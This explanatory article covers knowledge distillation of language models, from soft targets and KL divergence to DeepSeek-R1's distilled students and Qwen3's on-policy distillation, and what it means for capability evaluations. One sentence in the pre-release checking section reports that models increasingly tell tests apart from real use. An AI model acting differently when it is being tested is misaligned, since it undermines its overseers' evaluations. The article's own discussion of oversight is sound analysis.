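# Distillation of frontier AI models into smaller models, and what it means for oversight

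## How a large model teaches a smaller one

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. AI companies use distillation mainly to make cheaper and faster versions of their best models. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes this practice as routine in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Academic researchers also distil models, as do competitors, who sometimes break the terms set by the teacher's owner. US developers have accused several Chinese firms of doing this. Distillation also matters to people who check AI models for dangerous abilities, because one teacher can be used to train any number of students.

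### What a language model computes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris", with a little left for "a", "located" and thousands of other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a next-token classifier. This view is useful here because researchers invented distillation for programs that sorted inputs such as images and sounds into classes, and a language model does the same kind of sorting with one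 class per token.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own answers and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic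 check, such as whether a program runs. The model also acquires most of its refusals of dangerous requests during post-training.

Running a finished model costs money every time someone uses it, and the amount depends heavily on the model's size. Each new token requires arithmetic with the model's parameters, so a smaller model needs less computation and usually answers sooner. It also needs less memory. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds, while 8 billion take up 16 gigabytes. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic, but they must still keep the full set in memory. Busbridge and colleagues point out that running a model over its working life typically costs more than pretraining it.

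One way to get a capable small model is to pretrain it for much longer than its size would seem to justify. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the usual rule of thumb for spending a training budget efficiently. Longer training has diminishing returns, and trillions of tokens are expensive to process. Distillation is another way, since a student model can learn more from each token if a teacher model has already predicted what could plausibly come next.

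### From model compression to soft targets

The idea goes back to 2006, when Cristian Buciluă and colleagues published it under the name "model compression". Their teacher was an ensemble, a large collection of models whose predictions are pooled. Ensembles were accurate but slow and bulky. Buciluă and colleagues collected or generated a large amount of unlabelled data, labelled it with the ensemble, and trained a single neural network on it. Much of their effort went into the data, because the network had to train on inputs like those it would later receive. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) describes their solution, a procedure called MUNGE that created new examples by combining and perturbing old ones.

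*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that the resulting networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. (Rich Caruana had also worked on the 2006 paper.) It adds that a small network trained directly on the original labelled data often could not reach the accuracy that the same network reached by imitating a bigger one. The small network could therefore represent the better solution, but ordinary training failed to find it.

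Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name and explained why imitation helps. An ordinary "hard" label assigns an image to a single class, such as the digit 2. A teacher's output is a "soft target", which gives a probability for every class. The probabilities of the wrong answers show which 2s look a bit like a 3 and which look more like a 7, and therefore something about how the teacher will treat images it has not seen.

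The trouble is that a confident teacher leaves very little probability for the wrong answers. In one of their examples, an image of a 2 has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. The ratio between those two numbers is informative, but both are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, *T*, to the softmax:

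qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class *i* and qᵢ is its probability. At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher *T* flattens the distribution. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, a temperature of 20 would change the probabilities in the example to roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, so the student could learn from all three. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then uses a temperature of 1 after training.

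Where correct labels exist, the student can learn from those as well. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

L = α · T² · KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student) + (1 − α) · CE(y, P_student)

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the next example works through, to measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both at temperature *T*. The second term is the ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy with the correct label *y* at a temperature of 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the second term considerably less weight than the first. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² corrects for this.

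"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting, and soft targets provide some. In a second test, on speech recognition, the student kept more than 80% of the accuracy that an ensemble of ten models had gained over a single model, though it was no larger than any one of the ten.

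In one experiment in the paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the small probability of being a 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from a single parameter that made 3 too unlikely for every image, and after they corrected it (using the test set to choose the correction), the student got 98.6% of the threes right. Papamakarios trained a student on images of random noise labelled by an ensemble of 30 networks, and the student classified about 92% of real digits correctly. Recognising digits is an easy problem, so these results are only limited evidence about language models. But they show that a student can learn an ability from examples that do not contain it, which makes it risky to judge what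 a student will learn by looking through its training data.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some point in a text only three tokens are possible. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the forward KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

| Token | Teacher, p | Student, q | p ln(p/q) | q − p |
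| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | +0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 | 0 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two distributions were the same, and it is positive otherwise. Many papers instead minimise the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which here is 0.887. This has the same effect, because the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, here 0.802, which the student cannot change (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

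The last column of the table gives the direction of the training step. Hinton and colleagues showed that the slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (q − p)/T, so at a temperature of 1, training raises the logit of A and lowers those of B and C. One step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would move the student's probabilities for A, B and C to about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17 and cut the divergence to 0.036. In a real network, training can change the logits only by changing parameters that also affect the predictions for every other text, so a small student ends up with a compromise across all of them.

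In ordinary pretraining on the same text, if the next token happened to be A, the target would be 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so training would push the probabilities of B and C towards zero. The teacher's target instead trains the model towards 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. With enough text, ordinary training would also teach the model that B and C are sometimes right, because they would appear in similar places, but the soft target provides that information at once.

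"Forward" refers to the order of the two distributions. Swapping them gives the reverse KL divergence, which is about 0.092 here. The choice matters when the student is too small to match its teacher exactly. Song and Zheng explain that forward KL puts the weight on tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

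The recipe has become simpler for language models in at least one respect. Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students, and that training on the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as the best mix of those probabilities and the real next tokens. This is probably because the next word of a text is uncertain, so the teacher's targets are already fairly soft.

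### What the trainer can get from the teacher

The example assumes that whoever trains the student can read the teacher's probabilities. This is white-box distillation, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as distillation with full access to the teacher's internal representations or token-level probabilities. A model's owner has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. They can record all the teacher's logits for each token of the training text, or only the largest few for each token to save storage.

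Black-box distillation uses only the teacher's text. Outsiders have little choice but to use it with proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, the examples in *SODA* (2026), because they can obtain only generated text. The standard method is to collect many prompts, save the teacher's responses, and train the student to predict those responses token by token, as if they were ordinary text. In the worked example, the trainer would see one randomly drawn token, which would be A seven times in ten. Repeated draws would eventually reveal the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the same context hardly ever recurs in long texts, so the student usually has only one draw to learn from and loses the detail about near misses that made soft targets attractive.

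Training on text also has advantages. The student does not need to share the teacher's vocabulary, and a long answer can include the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's developers used such reasoning to train small models. Toner observes that the meaning of "distillation" has shifted accordingly. In 2015 it meant matching the probabilities of image and speech classifiers, and it now often means prompting one model to write training data for another. In on-policy distillation, which Qwen3's developers used for their small models, the student writes the text instead and the teacher scores each token.

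### Why a student is a new model

Distillation is one of several ways to make a model cheaper to run. Two others, quantisation and pruning, start from the parameters of the finished model and may damage some of its abilities. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the 140 gigabytes mentioned earlier to 35. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, either single connections or whole layers. A distilled student has its own parameters, can have a different design from its teacher, and may have been pretrained separately before training on the teacher's outputs. Developers can combine these methods, for instance by pruning a model and then using the original as a teacher to repair the damage.

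Busbridge and colleagues trained many pairs of teacher and student models, ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and measured how well each student predicted held-out text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which improving the teacher made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in what the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size. Some students outperformed their teachers. Given enough data or computation, however, a model of the same size as the student does at least as well when trained without a teacher, so distillation is worthwhile mainly when the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

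These results concern how well a student predicts text on average, and a student can do well on average while differing from its teacher in important ways. Van Duijn and colleagues mention earlier findings that students which imitate a teacher's style can be less factually accurate than the teacher, and that this gap tends to show up only in targeted tests. The same may be true of dangerous abilities, or of the habit of refusing to use them, so both need to be tested directly.

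### Checking a model before release

Oversight here means finding out whether a model could do serious harm and limiting that harm. It begins with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for example. Developers respond to the results with safeguards. Some are part of the model, such as trained refusals, and others surround it, such as filters on requests and answers or monitoring of customers' accounts. Since any safeguard can fail, developers increasingly combine several, a strategy that the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth". For major releases, many developers publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards.

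All this affects whether a company keeps a model for internal use, sells access to it, or publishes its parameters. Publication is hard to reverse, and the only safeguards left are those inside the model, which anyone who downloads it can try to train away. The evidence behind these decisions is often weak. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has since become harder, as models more often distinguish a test from real use.

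Evaluations are also specific to the model that was tested. A student may be too weak to need its teacher's precautions, in which case repeating every test would waste effort, or it may have the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns of the second case when outsiders copy a model, because the filters and monitoring stay with the original developer and the training data may not carry over the refusals. A company that distils its own model can add safeguards to the student, but it still has to decide which of the teacher's test results it can rely on.

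## Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, along with six smaller models trained to reason in the same way. DeepSeek described the training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the journal *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The six smaller models are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the standard example of off-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from text its teacher has already written. Researchers have since learned a good deal about the limitations of off-policy distillation.

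### How DeepSeek made the traces

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarding it only for a correct final answer in the required format. During training, its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and came to include more checking and changes of approach, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand tidied-up reasoning traces and ran reinforcement learning again.

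The model that came out of this stage wrote the traces for the students. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. It could check many answers with simple rules, for example by running a program against test cases. For other problems, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Roughly 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from data used to train DeepSeek-V3.

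| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The data total about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain R1's base model. DeepSeek estimates that creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours, worth about $10,000 at rental prices, while the reinforcement learning and other training for R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU hours.

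DeepSeek used the same examples to train R1 itself, which then went through another round of reinforcement learning. The students therefore learned from a slightly weaker model than the released R1. Their teacher scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, and the released R1 scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek used four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family as students. It fine-tuned each one on the saved text for two or three passes. Although DeepSeek had access to its own model's token probabilities, it used black-box distillation, training the students only on the text, so an outsider with the same text could have followed the same procedure. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

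### The students' scores

DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench and Codeforces). The Codeforces figures are ratings, like chess ratings, and the others are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
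| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
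| Student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 32-billion-parameter student achieved 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of its score on both the science questions and LiveCodeBench, with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student attracted attention because it beat GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, at mathematics. It also had a higher Codeforces rating, but it got only about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench, and 33.8% on a science test where guessing would get 25%.

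The starting model also mattered. The two smallest Qwen students, including the 7B model, started from models Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The 7B Qwen student beat the 8B Llama student on both mathematics tests, but they were level in science and the Llama student was slightly better at programming. The effects of distillation and the starting model cannot be separated in these scores.

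Some of the scores may also be too high because of contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, and took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrased questions. The filter also could not cover the data Alibaba and Meta used in pretraining.

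### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning taught the teacher to reason, it might do the same for a small model directly. To find out, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so it made over five million attempts in all. The method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward *r* with those of the other answers to the same question:

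Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns a reward of 1, the right ones get a value of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A written trace can show it a solution it would almost never find by itself.

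The distilled model scored higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test. It scored 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The gaps were smaller on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%). DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the more economical way to improve small models, but that advancing beyond human intelligence might still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

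DeepSeek compared distillation with only one reinforcement learning recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later model, trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen2.5-32B base, outperformed its distilled counterpart. DeepSeek's comparison also left the cost of producing R1 out of the student's training cost.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

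Busbridge and colleagues, whose experiments at Apple came up in the previous section, worked out how the teacher's cost changes the answer. They studied pretraining, with students learning from a teacher's full token probabilities on ordinary web text, and measured success by cross-entropy, for which lower is better. Their scaling law predicts the student's cross-entropy, L_S, to within about 1%:

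L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, and L̃_S is what the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more data. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, and eventually the second rises by more than the first falls, which is called the capacity gap. The teacher's size does not appear in the formula because it affects the student only through L_T.

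The computation has up to three parts: training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and pretraining the teacher. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training it takes roughly six. A student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens would take 2.8 × 10²⁰. Pretraining that teacher on 140 billion tokens would take about 5.9 × 10²¹, or 49 times as much as training the student.

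When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's pretraining in the compute budget for a single student, training without a teacher always produced a better model for the same total compute. Distillation is therefore worthwhile only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even when they left the teacher's compute out of the budget, ordinary training caught up once the student's budget was large enough. That threshold was higher for larger students, so at a given budget the smallest models were the most likely to do better without a teacher.

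R1 easily met the condition about the teacher's cost, because it was a product in its own right and one set of its traces was used to train six students. The exact thresholds do not apply, because those students were already pretrained and learned from text alone. An outsider who can obtain a teacher's text cheaply also has a strong incentive to distil, because someone else has paid for the teacher, which is the most expensive part.

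### Small students and long traces

A similar capacity gap appears when small models are trained on reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they compared long traces, with much reflection and reconsideration, with concise solutions from a different model of the same size. In another, they compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

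| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and those with 7 billion or more learned more from long ones. The Llama models followed the same pattern. The teacher's strength mattered less, and only the very smallest students did better with a weaker teacher. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They reduced it by mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. This raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than either kind of trace did alone.

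DeepSeek's 1.5B student nevertheless scored 83.9% on MATH-500 after learning from very long traces. Much of the difference is probably due to the amount of data, since DeepSeek used more than a hundred times as many examples. *Through the Valley* (2025) found that training on 8,000 long traces lowered accuracy in every model family it tested, apparently because the models learned to write at length before they learned to reason well. With more data, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters eventually passed their original scores, but smaller ones struggled to recover fully. DeepSeek's 1.5B student also started from a model specialized in mathematics, and Li and colleagues found a smaller gap in models of that kind.

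Their testing method may also have exaggerated the gap. They always took the model's most probable next token and stopped answers at 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek avoided always taking the most probable token because it made models with long answers repeat themselves more often. Both choices would lower the scores of a student trained on long traces more than those of one trained on short traces. The gap is therefore good evidence that a small set of long traces can be bad training data for a small model, but weaker evidence of a fixed limit on what such a model can learn.

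### Drifting away from the teacher's text

During off-policy training, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it matters more in long answers. If a student had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, it would get through 6,094 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples, without such an error only 54% of the time.

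*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model trained only on expert text never learns to recover from mistakes, because its training treats every earlier step as correct. R1's traces are a partial exception because DeepSeek's filter checked the final answer, so a trace could contain a false start as long as the teacher model corrected it and solved the problem. But the traces show recovery only from the teacher's mistakes, and a student model with 1.5 billion parameters will make others.

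In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the drift in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had already been trained on a larger model's traces. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after its teacher's text, and found the difference grew as the reasoning got longer. Some divergence is harmless because a problem can have more than one good solution, so this comparison measures drift better than error.

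The usual remedy is on-policy distillation, which trains the student on text it has written itself. But Wang and colleagues found that after the student writes a flawed passage, the teacher tends to give low probabilities to whatever the student writes next and offers little useful guidance. They let the student write until its steps became too improbable under the teacher, then went back to the last sound step and had the teacher continue from there. The training text kept the student's error, followed by the teacher's correction, so that the student would learn to correct itself. This improved average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3%.

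Drift does not always make off-policy training worse than on-policy training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned off-policy methods could combine the skills of several specialist teachers in one student about as well as on-policy distillation. The teachers in such work are often trained from the same base model as the student, so the student probably drifts less from their text than a small Llama model would from R1's.

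Developers now use both approaches. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, reports in its overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) that training a small student to match a large teacher is still widespread. It cites Alibaba's small Qwen3 models as an example and infers that Google's Gemma 4 also used some form of distillation. The biggest change since R1 is that developers also distil between models of the same size. DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field and then merged the experts into DeepSeek-V4 by on-policy distillation, and NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. As of late 2026, small open reasoning models often go through several kinds of training, and a common first step is fine-tuning on traces, as with the R1 students.

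### Unfamiliar tasks

Critics of distillation have long suspected that student models match their teachers on popular benchmarks but do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The classic evidence is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which examined open models fine-tuned on the answers of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models copied the originals' style and persona and followed instructions better than before, and paid human raters had trouble telling the two apart. But their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving improved little.

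The R1 students contradict part of this finding, since they became good at coding and problem solving. They started from stronger models, and their training text included reasoning as well as answers. Recent experiments suggest that the reasoning matters more than whether the answer is right. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained some students only on the 22,222 solutions that reached the right answer and others only on the 25,778 that did not. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones.

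The students even improved on problems for which they had seen only wrong solutions. One 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on its own training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% of a student trained on right solutions. The range of problems also made little difference, as 500 problems with 128 attempted solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with 4 each. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn to organise what they already know into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. A single slip can spoil the answer to an otherwise sound solution, which would explain why wrong solutions are still useful.

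This way of working carries over to other subjects. All the training problems were mathematical, but the same student's average score on tests of science, general reasoning and coding rose from 27.4% to 37.3% after training on correct solutions, and to 38.9% after training on wrong ones. Most of the students were base models with no earlier training as assistants, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions also improved, from 25.7% to 32.2%.

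All of these tests involve reasoning, and the results are worse for other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems often made models worse at tasks that did not require reasoning, while reinforcement learning on mathematics generally did not. DeepSeek may have limited such losses by including about 178,000 general examples, but its published results don't show whether it did, because it tested the students only on mathematics, science and programming.

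Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* that students trained on fixed traces also often fail when a question needs a fact or calculation missing from the traces. They trained Qwen2.5 models on records of a 32-billion-parameter teacher searching Wikipedia and running Python code, and compared them with students trained on ordinary written reasoning. The students with tools did better, especially on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Averaged over eight tests, a tool-using student with 0.5 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.5 billion, and one with 3 billion beat an ordinary one with 7 billion. The students with tools had extra help, because at each step they could generate eight possible actions and choose the one whose result was most consistent with the others.

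Student models can apply their teacher's way of reasoning to subjects that never appear in the traces they were trained on. They are short of facts, but a search engine can supply many of the ones they lack. A dangerous-capability evaluation that makes a student work from memory could therefore underestimate what it can do with internet access.

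## Qwen3's small models, corrected token by token by a larger one

In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The two strongest went through four stages of post-training that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the other six skipped those stages and learned from the two strongest instead. The students first trained on text their teachers had written, much as the DeepSeek-R1 students did. Then, in a step called on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers and a teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. This step addresses the drift described in the previous section, because a student that trains on its own text gets guidance about what to do after its own mistakes.

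### The training loop

One round of on-policy distillation has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The training software compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer, and the updated student writes new answers.

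Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54" halfway through a solution. The teacher gives "54" a probability near zero, so training makes the student less likely to write it. At the next few positions, with the mistake now in its context, the teacher may favour words that begin a correction.

This method saves compute because the teacher only scores the student's text and doesn't generate any of its own. A model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can score every token of a finished text in a single pass. The standard form of the method requires the teacher's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it with a closed model as the teacher.

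Song and Zheng trace the idea to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a program to imitate an expert. If an imitator makes errors at a small rate ε on the expert's own path, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT² in the worst case, because one slip leads to unfamiliar situations where more slips follow. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches slows this growth, provided that the expert can show how to recover from the learner's mistakes, which a language model in the expert's role cannot always do.

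### Reverse KL

Most recent versions of the loop minimise the reverse KL divergence at each token of the student's answer. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, as before, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The table applies this to the three-token example from the first section.

| Token | Teacher, p | Student, q | q ln(q/p) | Score if written, ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
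| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1682 | +0.336 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1216 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1386 | −0.693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0920 | |

The reverse divergence is 0.092 nats, against 0.085 for the forward one. The last column shows a common shortcut, which uses only the token the student wrote. That token's score is positive if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and training then reinforces it. The student writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.092. This is the negative of the reverse divergence, so the shortcut is noisy but correct on average.

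The two directions differ little here, but they can have very different effects on a student that is too small to match its teacher. For example, a teacher might give a probability of 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one, while a weak student can only either spread its probability (0.35, 0.35 and 0.30) or concentrate it on one good continuation (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02). Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student (0.28 against 0.59) because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student (0.40 against 0.58) because it penalises giving a high probability to something the teacher rarely does. The concentrated student writes the bad continuation 2% of the time, compared with 30% for the other.

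Reverse KL makes the student's output less varied, because a student that commits to one good continuation seldom uses the other. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens poorly. It also reports that researchers increasingly prefer reverse KL because it tends to give better results in practice.

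### How the method developed

Two research groups brought the loop to language models in June 2023. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed a general version that lets the trainer choose what fraction of the training text the student writes itself, from none to all, and which measure of divergence between student and teacher to use. They used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. When the students wrote all the text, they improved on average 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. The best measure of divergence depended on the task. Moving from forward to reverse KL divergence made the students' output less varied but often better.

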